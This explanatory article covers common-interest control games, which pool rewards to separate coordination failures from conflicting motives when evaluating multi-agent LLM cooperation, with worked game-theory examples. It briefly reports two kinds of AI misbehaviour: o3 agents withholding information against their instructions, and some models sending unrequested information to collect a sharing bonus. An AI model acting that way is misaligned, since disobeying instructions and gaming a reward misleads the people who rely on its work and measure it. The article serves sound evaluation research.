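# Common-interest control games: separating coordination skill from conflicting motives when measuring cooperation

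## What is a common-interest control game, and what problem does it solve?

A common-interest control game is a version of a group task in which all participants always receive the same payoff as one another. Researchers compare it with the original task, in which the participants' interests partly conflict, using the same participants and, as far as possible, the same rules. A group can do badly in the original task because its members want different things, or because they cannot act together even when they want the same thing. Researchers often cannot tell which from the original score alone, and the comparison helps them find out. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It applies equally to people, to agents that learn by reinforcement (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), and to agents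 that run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

The difficulty appears in GovSim, the environment that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five LLM agents share a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Each agent's reward is its own catch. If all five take 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 each time, and each agent ends the twelve-month simulation with 120 tons. If they each take 12 tons instead, the lake starts the second month at 80 tons and the third at 40. They catch those last 40 tons, and each agent ends with 32.

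Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on this lake and on two tasks with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Most models never did, and several used up everything in the first month every time. Newer models also fail often. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a similar fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and added a minimum need of 7 units of fish per agent per round. The full lake could yield 50 units a round, and the five agents needed only 35. Even so, groups that could not make binding rules got through twelve rounds with no agent starving in only 52.5% of runs.

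One explanation for these failures is that the agents' interests conflict. An agent keeps all of a ton it catches today. If it leaves that ton in the lake, the ton becomes two by next month, but if the five agents then share the catch equally, the agent who held back gets only 0.4 of a ton. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, lists GovSim under conflict. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. Agents with that weakness would empty the lake even if they pooled all their fish.

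The results give some support to both explanations, skill and motives. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource alive longer (a correlation of 0.83). This suggests that skill matters, but stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show which ability was responsible. Motives clearly matter too, because the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when the experimenters added a newcomer with orders to maximise its own profit to a group of GPT-4o agents. Survival times rose when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, but this result is ambiguous because the question both helps agents forecast and appeals to their morals.

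Coordination skill is the ability of agents who want the same outcome to reach it together. Cooperative disposition is an agent's willingness to act for the group's benefit when its own payoff does not require it. A group with strong coordination skill but no cooperative disposition may still ruin the lake, and so may a group of well-meaning agents who cannot do the necessary calculations.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

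In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome. For a learning agent, it is the reward. Group welfare is the sum or average of all the payoffs, which are equivalent measures when the group size is fixed. For example, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) scores a group of learning agents by its average reward. Welfare in this sense measures how far the players get what they value, which may not be good for them or for anyone else.

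An action is a best response if no other action would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others do. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing their action alone. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than another outcome would, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

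| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is Row's best response either way, and Column faces the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. It gives a total welfare of 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Even flawless reasoners will defect every time if they care only about their own payoffs.

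The meeting game has a different structure. Ann and Ben want to spend the evening together but cannot reach each other beforehand. Ann would rather meet at the café, Ben in the park. (Game theorists know it as the Battle of the Sexes, the name it has in textbooks such as *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011).)

| Meeting game | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
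| **Ann goes to the park** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both meetings are Nash equilibria with a welfare of 3, and if the players miss each other, both get zero. They could miss each other for different reasons. Each may have insisted on their own favourite place, which would suggest that the conflict of interest was to blame. Each may have politely gone to the other's favourite. Or neither may have known what to expect and both tossed a coin, which leads to a miss half the time. A miss gives the same scores in all three cases, so the scores can't show why it happened. *SODE* (2026), a framework for analysing how LLM agents behave in social dilemmas, is motivated by the same worry that identical scores can hide quite different conduct, such as cooperation that is really passive compliance and easy to exploit.

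### What counts as a common interest

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, arrange games along a line from pure common interest, where any increase in one agent's payoff goes with an increase in everyone else's, to pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games, including both of the games above, lie in between. Row and Column agree that 3 each is better than 1 each, but they disagree about who should get the 5. Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, counting only how players rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common.

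Definitions of "common interest" differ in strictness. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, require only that one outcome be better for every player than all the others. They use "common payoffs" for games in which the players' payoffs are equal at every outcome. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) uses "common interests" only for these equal-payoff games. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write the equal-payoff condition for N learning agents as R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N, where Rᵢ is agent i's reward function.

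A control game needs the strict version of common interest, in which the players always receive equal payoffs. The stag hunt described by Dafoe and colleagues shows why. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Both hunters rank the joint stag hunt first, so the game passes the loose test. But a hunter who doubts the other can hunt hare and leave the partner to bear the whole loss. If both end up hunting hare, self-protection at the partner's expense remains a possible explanation. Equal payoffs rule this out because no player can avoid a loss that another suffers. Symmetrical positions are not enough, since two agents who want a prize that only one can win are in symmetrical positions but have conflicting interests, unlike teammates who win or lose together.

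When players have equal payoffs, the outcome that is best for everyone is always a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by leaving it would raise everyone's payoff above the best possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each player gains by defecting. But a game with equal payoffs can also have worse equilibria. In Aumann and Sorin's opening example, two players get 2 each if they match in one way, 1 each if they match in another, and 0 if they fail to match. A pair getting 1 each is in equilibrium, because a player who switches alone reduces both payoffs to 0.

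### Pooling the reward

The control game keeps the task, pools the reward and measures how much failure remains. In the fishery, each agent could earn the total catch of all five instead of its own. If the group is fishing sustainably, taking an extra ton then adds one ton to everyone's reward but removes two from next month's possible catch. Until the last month, no agent that understands the lake has a reason to take it. Conflicting payoffs therefore cannot be the cause if the lake still dies, but they probably were the cause in the original game if the lake now thrives.

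Pooling payoffs removes more of the difficulty from some games than from others. In the prisoner's dilemma with pooled payoffs, each player gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is now each player's best choice whatever the other does, so they have nothing to coordinate. A pair that still defects has misread the game or does not care about its reward. In the meeting game, Ann and Ben each get 3 wherever they meet, so they no longer disagree about the place. But they still have to guess the same place, and the payoffs don't help them do it.

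Agents that want the same thing can still often fail to coordinate. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two language models both wanted to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, but one had learned from American driving rules to pull over to the right and the other from Indian rules to pull over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this special training failed in 2 of 40. Agents can also fail because each has only part of the information. In tests from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and each agent held facts that the others lacked. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents found the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always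 found it. Because agents can fail this often in tasks with no built-in conflict, we should not assume that selfishness explains a low score in a task that has one.

### Why the cause matters

Coordination failures and conflicts of interest call for different remedies. For agents with the same goal, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends work on communication, conventions and agents' ability to predict one another. If such agents can talk, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. The same announcement does little in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate leaves defection as profitable as before. Incentives, enforceable commitments and outside governance are more useful there. According to the survey, coordination failures should fade as AI systems become more capable, but conflict may get worse because more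 capable agents can also be better at pursuing selfish ends. An evaluator who confuses the two problems will choose the wrong remedy and may also wrongly expect conflict to fade as systems improve.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that different remedies helped models that lacked competence and models that withheld information. Groups of ten agents needed pieces of information from one another to complete tasks. Senders lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told everyone to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what perfect play would have achieved, and groups of GPT-4.1-mini completed 6%. When software answered every request automatically, the o3 groups rose to 95%, so their agents had been capable of the tasks but had failed to pass information on. The GPT-4.1-mini groups reached only 14%, which points to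 poor execution. Explicit instructions on what to do at each step roughly doubled the output of the models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

The o3 result also makes control games harder to interpret. Those agents withheld information against their instructions, even though they gained nothing by it. A shared reward removes the conflict between agents' payoffs, but it doesn't ensure that agents will pursue those payoffs. If agents still fail to cooperate under a shared reward, the cause may be their disposition rather than poor coordination skill.

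## How is a mixed-motive game turned into one with a shared reward?

The simplest way to build a control version of a game is to pool the payoffs and change nothing else. Each agent's reward becomes either the group's total or its average. If there are n agents and rᵢ is what agent i would have earned in the original game, each agent's shared reward U is one of these:

- Sum: U = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ
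- Mean: U = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

For agents that maximise their expected reward, the sum and the mean of the players' payoffs are equivalent, because dividing every payoff by the number of players doesn't change which action is best. People and language models may respond differently to the two. If each of five fishers catches 10 tons, each sees a reward of 50 under the sum and 10 under the mean. The mean matches what they would have seen in the original game, so it is the smaller change. The sum is still common, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated social dilemmas for reinforcement-learning agents, describes the shared reward as typically the total.

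Adding payoffs only makes sense if a unit is worth the same whoever receives it. This is roughly true of tons of fish and dollars, but many payoffs only express what a player prefers. In the meeting game, Ann got 2 at the café and 1 in the park. Payoffs of 20 and 10 would describe the same preferences and leave the original game's equilibria unchanged. But the mean payoff would then be 10.5 at the café and 6 in the park, instead of 1.5 at both, so the experimenter's choice of units would give Ann and Ben an obvious place to meet.

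*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows a related difficulty for AI agents that act on behalf of people. Agents that share their users' preferences exactly and cooperate perfectly can still miss the outcome with the highest total welfare for the users. This can happen when the agents' payoffs give the users different relative weights than the welfare measure does.

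### What pooling removes

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every two-player game into a part that the players share and a part over which they compete. If an outcome pays A to one player and B to the other, then:

- A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2
- B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The half-sum, (A + B)/2, is the players' mean payoff. It is the same for both players, so using it alone as the reward gives the control version. Pooling removes the half-difference, which is the part of the game where the players conflict. The half-difference has opposite signs for the two players, so it forms a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

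*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) splits the two players' payoffs, A and B, into a shared part C and a zero-sum part D, so that A = C + D and B = C − D. Adding the two equations gives C = (A + B)/2, and subtracting the second from the first gives D = (A − B)/2, so no other split into a shared part and a zero-sum part is possible.

The two example games split as follows. Row's payoff or Ann's comes first.

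| Outcome | Original payoffs | Shared part (control version) | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Column cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Meeting game** | | | |
| Both go to the café | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Both go to the park | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
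| They miss each other | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part favors cooperating and the zero-sum part favors defecting. If Column cooperates, Row loses 0.5 in the shared part by defecting but gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part, for a net gain of 2. If Column defects, Row loses 1.5 and gains 2.5, for a net gain of 1. Without the zero-sum part, defecting always lowers the shared reward, so the control version is trivial and leaves the players nothing to coordinate.

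The control version of the meeting game still has two equally good equilibria. Suppose the players can't communicate and have no convention to follow. In one equilibrium of the original game, each player goes to their own favourite place two-thirds of the time, and they meet about 44% of the time. In the corresponding equilibrium of the control version, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, and they meet half the time. Removing the conflict therefore raises their meeting rate by less than 6 percentage points, and nearly all of the failure remains.

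Pooling works the same way for larger groups. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) show in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* that a game with any number of players can be split in exactly one way into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. The common-interest game pays every player the mean payoff, and the zero-sum game pays each player their own payoff minus the mean. If five fishers average 10 tons in a month and one of them catches 14, that fisher's common-interest part is 10 and zero-sum part is +4.

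A derived common-interest game can also be useless as a control. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call two games strategically equivalent if a player who switches actions always gains or loses the same amount in both. Suppose that Row and Column each get 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. This common-interest game is strategically equivalent to the original prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a player who switches to defection gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players.

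This version preserves what a player gains by defecting but leaves out what the other player loses. That loss belongs to the "non-strategic" part of the other player's payoff, which depends only on what others do. According to *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), the non-strategic part doesn't affect a game's equilibria, only how efficient they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is why mutual defection is bad. Pooling the payoffs adds Column's loss to Row's reward, which gives Row a reason to avoid causing it. A control version therefore has to preserve the group's welfare at every outcome and let the individual incentives change.

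### When pooling creates a coordination problem

Now raise the temptation payoff, which a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 7. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since defection remains each player's best choice whatever the other does. But one player cooperating while the other defects now gives a total of 7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. The pooled game pays both players these means:

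| Temptation of 7, mean payoff to each player | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.5 | 1 |

Each player now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The two best outcomes are equally good, so the payoffs don't determine who should defect. If both players toss a coin, they average 2.75 each, which is less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. If both must cooperate with the same probability, the best choice is five times in six, which averages only 3.08. To get 3.5, they need a way to take different roles, such as a conversation, a convention or a rule that depends on who is Row.

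A low score in this control version is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about the original game. Two players who both defect may each have been trying to help the pair, expecting the other to cooperate. Two players who always cooperate each score 0.5 below the best possible, although many experimenters would hope to see mutual cooperation in the original. Pooling the rewards removes the conflict, but the players must now work out who cooperates and who defects, which mutual cooperation did not require.

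Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) would not count this game as a social dilemma. Their definition requires that switching from defection to cooperation raises total welfare whatever the other players do. Here, a player who switches while the other cooperates lowers total welfare from 7 to 6. But they note that other definitions allow games in which welfare is highest when some players defect, so an experimenter can't assume that a published dilemma will become easy once the rewards are pooled.

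For symmetrical games with two players and two actions, the check is simple. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R, the payoff for mutual defection P, the temptation payoff T and the payoff for cooperating against a defector S. Pooling has one of three effects, leaving aside ties:

| Condition | Example | What the players face after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2R > T + S > 2P | Prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 | Cooperation is always best |
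| T + S is greater than both 2R and 2P | Prisoner's dilemma with T = 7 | They must take different roles |
| T + S is less than both 2R and 2P | Stag hunt | They must match, and can get stuck on the worse match |

In the pooled stag hunt, the two players split the lone stag hunter's loss of 1.2. If both are hunting hare, a player who switches to stag lowers both players' rewards from 0 to −0.6, so hunting hare together is still an equilibrium.

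Kalai and Kalai's example shows that unequal players can have a similar problem. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1.

| Daily profits in dollars (mean) | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 (80) | 240, 200 (220) |
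| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 (340) | 300, 100 (200) |

In the original game, each vendor earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so both go there without having to predict the other's choice, and they earn a mean of $200. Pooling their earnings makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, with Vendor 1 at the beach and Vendor 2 at the airport for a mean of $340. But the reverse arrangement, with a mean of $220, is also an equilibrium, because either vendor would lower the mean by moving alone. Vendors who end up there have to switch places together to do better, which is a coordination problem they didn't have in the original game.

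### Sharing part of the reward

Experimenters can also reduce the conflict by degrees. Under a scheme that Willis and colleagues call reward exchange, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives:

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

If s = 1, agents keep all of their own rewards, so the original game is unchanged. In the control version, s = 1/n. The factor (1 − s)/(n − 1) then also equals 1/n, so each agent gets the mean of all the rewards. For values in between, the agents' interests still partly conflict, but less than in the original game. The scheme only redistributes rewards, so the total is the same for every s.

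In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep a share s of their own payoff and give the rest to the other player. With a temptation payoff of 5, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperation is better if s is below 3/5. A player facing a defector gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better if s is below 4/5. The players can therefore keep almost 60% of their own payoffs and still find cooperation best whatever the other does. With a temptation payoff of 7, they would have to keep less than 3/7, which means caring more about the other player's payoff than their own. Equal sharing isn't enough in that game because defecting against a cooperator raises the players' total payoff from 6 to 7.

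Willis and colleagues measure how strongly individual and group interests conflict by the highest value of s that still resolves the dilemma. This is 3/4 for a milder prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 4, but only 3/5 for a three-player version in which the benefit of each cooperative act is divided between the two other players. In a circle of three players, each of whom can help only the next, players can again keep only 3/5 if they share equally with everyone. They can keep 3/4 if they share only with the player whose actions affect them. A pooled game does not show this difference, because it removes all of the conflict at once.

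Guo and colleagues apply reward exchange to learning agents but label their runs by a different number, the ratio of what an agent gains from another agent's reward to what it gains from the same reward of its own. A ratio of 0 means no sharing and a ratio of 1 means full sharing. With n agents, each keeps a share s = 1/(1 + (n − 1) × ratio) of its reward, so at a ratio of 1/2 each agent keeps two thirds of its reward when there are two agents and one third when there are five. Partial sharing is useful in training because full sharing makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions earned a reward (the credit assignment problem).

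Some methods that make agents care about one another never produce equal payoffs. Guo and colleagues also train agents with a social value orientation, which is a target for how an agent's own reward should compare with the average reward of the others. Each agent receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows as the comparison moves away from the target. Suppose Ann and Ben both have equality as their target, and meeting at the café gives Ann 2 and Ben 1. They receive the same penalty because they are equally far from the target, so Ann still ends up 1 ahead and still prefers the café. The method may make agents more cooperative by changing their preferences about fairness, but they still prefer different outcomes.

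### Paying agents for helpful acts

Instead of pooling rewards, an experimenter can add a payment for acts that help the group. Yadav and colleagues did this in the task where agents needed information from one another. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed and originally earned nothing for helping others. The experimenters added $1,000 for each piece of information an agent truthfully passed on, and this money didn't come from the recipients.

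A bonus like this can make helping profitable without giving the agents a common interest. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 5 gives each player an extra 3 for cooperating. Each player now does best by cooperating, which earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. But when one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector gets 5. A player who wants to finish ahead of the other still has a reason to defect, so if the pair fails to cooperate, rivalry could be the cause.

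Bonuses can also reveal the solution to the agents, because the experimenter has to know which act is helpful and reward it. In the meeting game, a bonus of more than 2 for going to the café would make the café best for both players wherever the other went, so they would no longer need to coordinate. In the fishery, agents given a bonus for small catches would need to do much less forecasting. If scores rise, the cause may be the better incentive or the information the bonus reveals.

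Finally, an agent may chase the bonus instead of the result it was meant to encourage. Some of the models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment began to send information that nobody had requested. The software cancelled duplicate transfers, so the models could not collect the bonus repeatedly for the same piece. The researchers also measured success by the number of completed tasks. If they had counted the bonus money as welfare, a group could have appeared to improve just by sending more messages.

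### Telling agents to pursue the group total

The easiest way to give language-model agents a shared goal is to add a sentence to the prompt, as Yadav and colleagues did in their main experiment. Agent i's own revenue Rᵢ was $10,000 times the number of tasks it completed, and the environment recorded each agent's revenue. But Yadav and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise the overall revenue, R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. They call the mismatch between the two objectives the "instruction-utility gap".

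Since helping didn't change an agent's own score, the instructions only had to make agents prefer sending information to withholding it. In the fishery or the prisoner's dilemma, following the same instructions would mean accepting a lower individual score. If the group then did badly, the agents might lack coordination skill, or they might still have been pursuing their individual scores. The experimenter can make the second explanation less likely by showing agents the group total everywhere they would otherwise see individual scores.

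Switching to a shared reward has a less certain effect on language models than on reinforcement-learning agents. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase whatever reward the experimenter supplies. A language model in a simulated fishery usually receives no such training during the experiment, and its "reward" is text that it reads. Changing the text changes the stated goal, but experiments are needed to test whether the model pursues it.

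### Using a different game

Many evaluations test the agents separately on a game in which everyone wins or loses together, instead of converting the original game. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such set of tests, the LLM-Coordination Benchmark. It includes Overcooked, in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. The survey argues that because players of a purely cooperative game never have a reason to defect, any failure to cooperate reflects a lack of coordination ability.

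This argument assumes that agents pursue the shared goal, but the o3 agents that withheld information for no gain did not seem to. Even if the assumption holds, the result may not apply to another task. Language-model agents matched or beat specially trained reinforcement-learning agents on Overcooked, but on Hanabi most of them barely scored, while the trained agents were nearly perfect. An evaluator trying to explain a failure in the fishery would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these games they chose.

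The substitute game keeps the same agents but changes almost everything else, including the actions, the information and the amount of planning needed. Its score is also in different units, so subtracting it from the fishery score would be meaningless. A test like this can show that a model can coordinate in some setting, but not how much of a particular group's failure came from conflicting interests.

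### Giving one controller every decision

The single-controller condition removes the group. One agent makes every decision, or serves every user, and the experimenter compares its results with those of separate agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used this design for tasks in which several people's requests compete for one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared four arrangements:

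- **Coordinator:** one agent receives every user's request in a single context, meaning the text that a model can draw on when it acts.
- **Peer-to-peer team:** each user has a separate agent, and the agents can send messages to one another.
- **Silent team:** each user has a separate agent, but the agents have no channel for messages.
- **Solo:** one agent serves one user, with no other users competing for the resource.

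The users had different goals, and the team agents had no built-in shared goal. The researchers chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that a difference in results between the arrangements would reflect how the agents worked together rather than whether they could do the tasks.

A coordinator doesn't have to bargain with anyone, predict anyone or wait for a reply, and it has all the information, which can be a large advantage. In some of the clinic scenarios, the facts that showed a patient's case to be urgent arrived over two to five calls. The coordinator took every call and heard every fact, while the team split the calls among 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. If the team does worse than the coordinator, the cause could be loyalty to different patients, scattered information or poor communication. Comparing the team with the silent team helps separate out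 the effect of the message channel, but the silent team's agents also serve different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict.

Paliskara and colleagues also tested an arrangement partway between a team and a coordinator. Each user still had a separate agent, but they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value of the group's work. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice. When only the lead can change jobs, the decisions are centralised but the requests are still spread among the other agents, so the lead has to learn about them through messages, much as a manager would.

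*CooperBench* (2026) uses a single controller to answer a narrower question about coding agents. In its "Solo" condition, one agent writes two software features. In its "Coop" condition, two agents write one feature each. (The Solo agent corresponds to the coordinator in *Worse Together*, not to the agent that Paliskara and colleagues call solo.) The total workload is the same and the task has no built-in conflict of interest, so a lower success rate for two agents suggests that having to work together hurts performance. On long tasks, handling the whole workload could put the single agent at a disadvantage, and the comparison would then understate this effect.

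The separate agents in *Worse Together* also serve people with different goals, so comparing the team with the coordinator can't show how much of the loss comes from conflicting goals and how much from poor coordination. Measuring each part would require another team of separate agents with the same information and message channel, but with every agent receiving the group's reward.

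## What can be calculated from the two scores?

The comparison that *Worse Together* lacked, a team of separate agents that all receive the group's reward, makes it possible to divide a group's losses by cause. The full calculation uses the two scores from a matched pair and two further numbers:

- W*: welfare at the best possible outcome
- W_one: welfare when one controller makes every decision
- W_shared: welfare when separate agents share one reward
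- W_mixed: welfare when the same agents play the original mixed-motive game

All four use the payoffs of the original game, and welfare here means the average payoff per player. The total loss then splits as follows:

W* − W_mixed = (W* − W_one) + (W_one − W_shared) + (W_shared − W_mixed)

This always holds, because W_one and W_shared each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three parts are:

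- **Controller loss** (W* − W_one): the welfare lost because even a single decision-maker misses the best outcome.
- **Coordination loss** (W_one − W_shared): the welfare lost when separate agents with one goal replace the single controller.
- **Motive gap** (W_shared − W_mixed): the further welfare lost when the conflict of interest returns.

An example with invented scores uses the fishery with five agents. The best possible result is 130 tons per agent, from catching 10 tons a month for eleven months and 20 tons in the last month, when leaving fish in the lake no longer helps anyone. A single controller gets 125 tons per agent, separate agents with a pooled reward get 90, and the same agents with individual rewards get 40. The total loss is 90 tons, which consists of a controller loss of 5, a coordination loss of 35 and a motive gap of 50. Without W_one, the experimenter would know only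 that 40 of the 90 tons were still lost when the agents had no conflict, and could not tell whether the agents had trouble working together or did not understand the lake.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the coordination loss directly for eleven language models. They divided each of 32 puzzles into two halves, neither enough to find the answer. They compared a model's score on the whole puzzle with the score of two copies that each saw one half and could exchange messages. A single model could usually solve the puzzles, which keeps the controller loss small. The lone model also got one chance to revise its answer, since a pair has several rounds to catch mistakes.

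The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success when they had to work in pairs, and more capable models lost less. A perfect controller with all the information could never do worse than a pair, but real models are imperfect. In a few cases the pair scored higher, so a measured coordination loss can be negative. The loss also depends on the instructions. When Sun and colleagues added prompts to prevent four common mistakes, such as not asking the partner for missing facts, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss.

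### Worked examples

In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5, mutual cooperation gives a mean payoff of 3, so W* = 3. A single controller would choose mutual cooperation, and so would two players with pooled payoffs, so W_one and W_shared are also 3. Players who care only about their own payoffs both defect, so W_mixed = 1. The total loss is 2, and the motive gap accounts for all of it.

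The meeting game gives almost the opposite result. Any meeting is worth a mean of 1.5, and a single controller would simply send Ann and Ben to the same place, so W* and W_one are both 1.5. If they cannot communicate and have no convention to follow, a natural prediction for the original game is the equilibrium in which they meet about 44% of the time. That figure follows from each player randomising so that the other has no reason to favour either place:

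1. Let q be the probability that Ben goes to the café. Ann expects 2q from the café and 1 − q from the park. These are equal when q = 1/3.
2. By the same reasoning, Ann goes to the café with probability 2/3.
3. They meet at the café with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and in the park with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they meet 4/9 of the time.
4. W_mixed = 4/9 × 1.5 = 0.667.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the same expected payoff of 2/3 for each player in a game with these payoffs. *Asymmetric games on networks* (2020) points out that players in this equilibrium get less than they would from meeting at the place they like less, which is worth 1 here.

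In the control version, the players meet half the time, so W_shared = 0.75. The total loss in the original game is 1.5 − 0.667 = 0.833. Of this, 0.75 is coordination loss and 0.083 is the motive gap, so 90% of the loss remains when the players' motives don't conflict.

Stronger preferences raise the motive gap's share, but only up to a point. If each player's favourite place is worth 1 and the other place is worth s, the same steps give:

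Motive gap as a share of the total loss = (1 − s)² / (2(1 + s²))

The share is 10% with s = 1/2, as in the meeting game, and 40% with s = 1/10. It reaches only 50% even when the other player's favourite is worth nothing (s = 0), because the players would still have to guess each other's choice if they had no disagreement.

A game can also look like a case of selfishness and still have a small motive gap. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beach road, but each car loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 6 instead of 0), so both take it and W_mixed = 3. If they took different roads, the mean would be 4.

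With pooled payoffs, both cars get 3 if they share the motorway, 4 if they split up and 0 if they share the beach road. Splitting up is now best for both, but they have to settle which car takes the beach road. If they cannot communicate and must follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to take the motorway 80% of the time, which gives W_shared = 3.2. The motive gap therefore accounts for only 0.2 of the total loss of 1.

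All these figures depend on how the players behave. If Ann and Ben can talk, they may meet every time in both versions and lose nothing. If each always goes to their own favourite place in the original game, W_mixed is 0 and the motive gap rises to 0.75, half of the total loss. If they always meet at the café out of habit in the original game but toss coins in the control version, the motive gap is −0.75.

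### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is game theory's standard measure of how much welfare a group can lose in equilibrium. It is the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare, so 1 means no loss. The ratio is 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in its control version. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

Both depend on which equilibria count. If the players of the meeting game never randomise, every equilibrium is a successful meeting, so the price of anarchy is 1 and does not reflect the difficulty of coordinating. If they may randomise, it is 0.44 in the original game and 0.5 in the control version. The version without randomising is commonly used. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses it to judge the rewards that a designer gives to a system's agents.

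The price of anarchy describes what could happen at an equilibrium, while W_mixed and W_shared describe what a particular group did. Real agents may do better than the worst equilibrium or may not reach an equilibrium at all.

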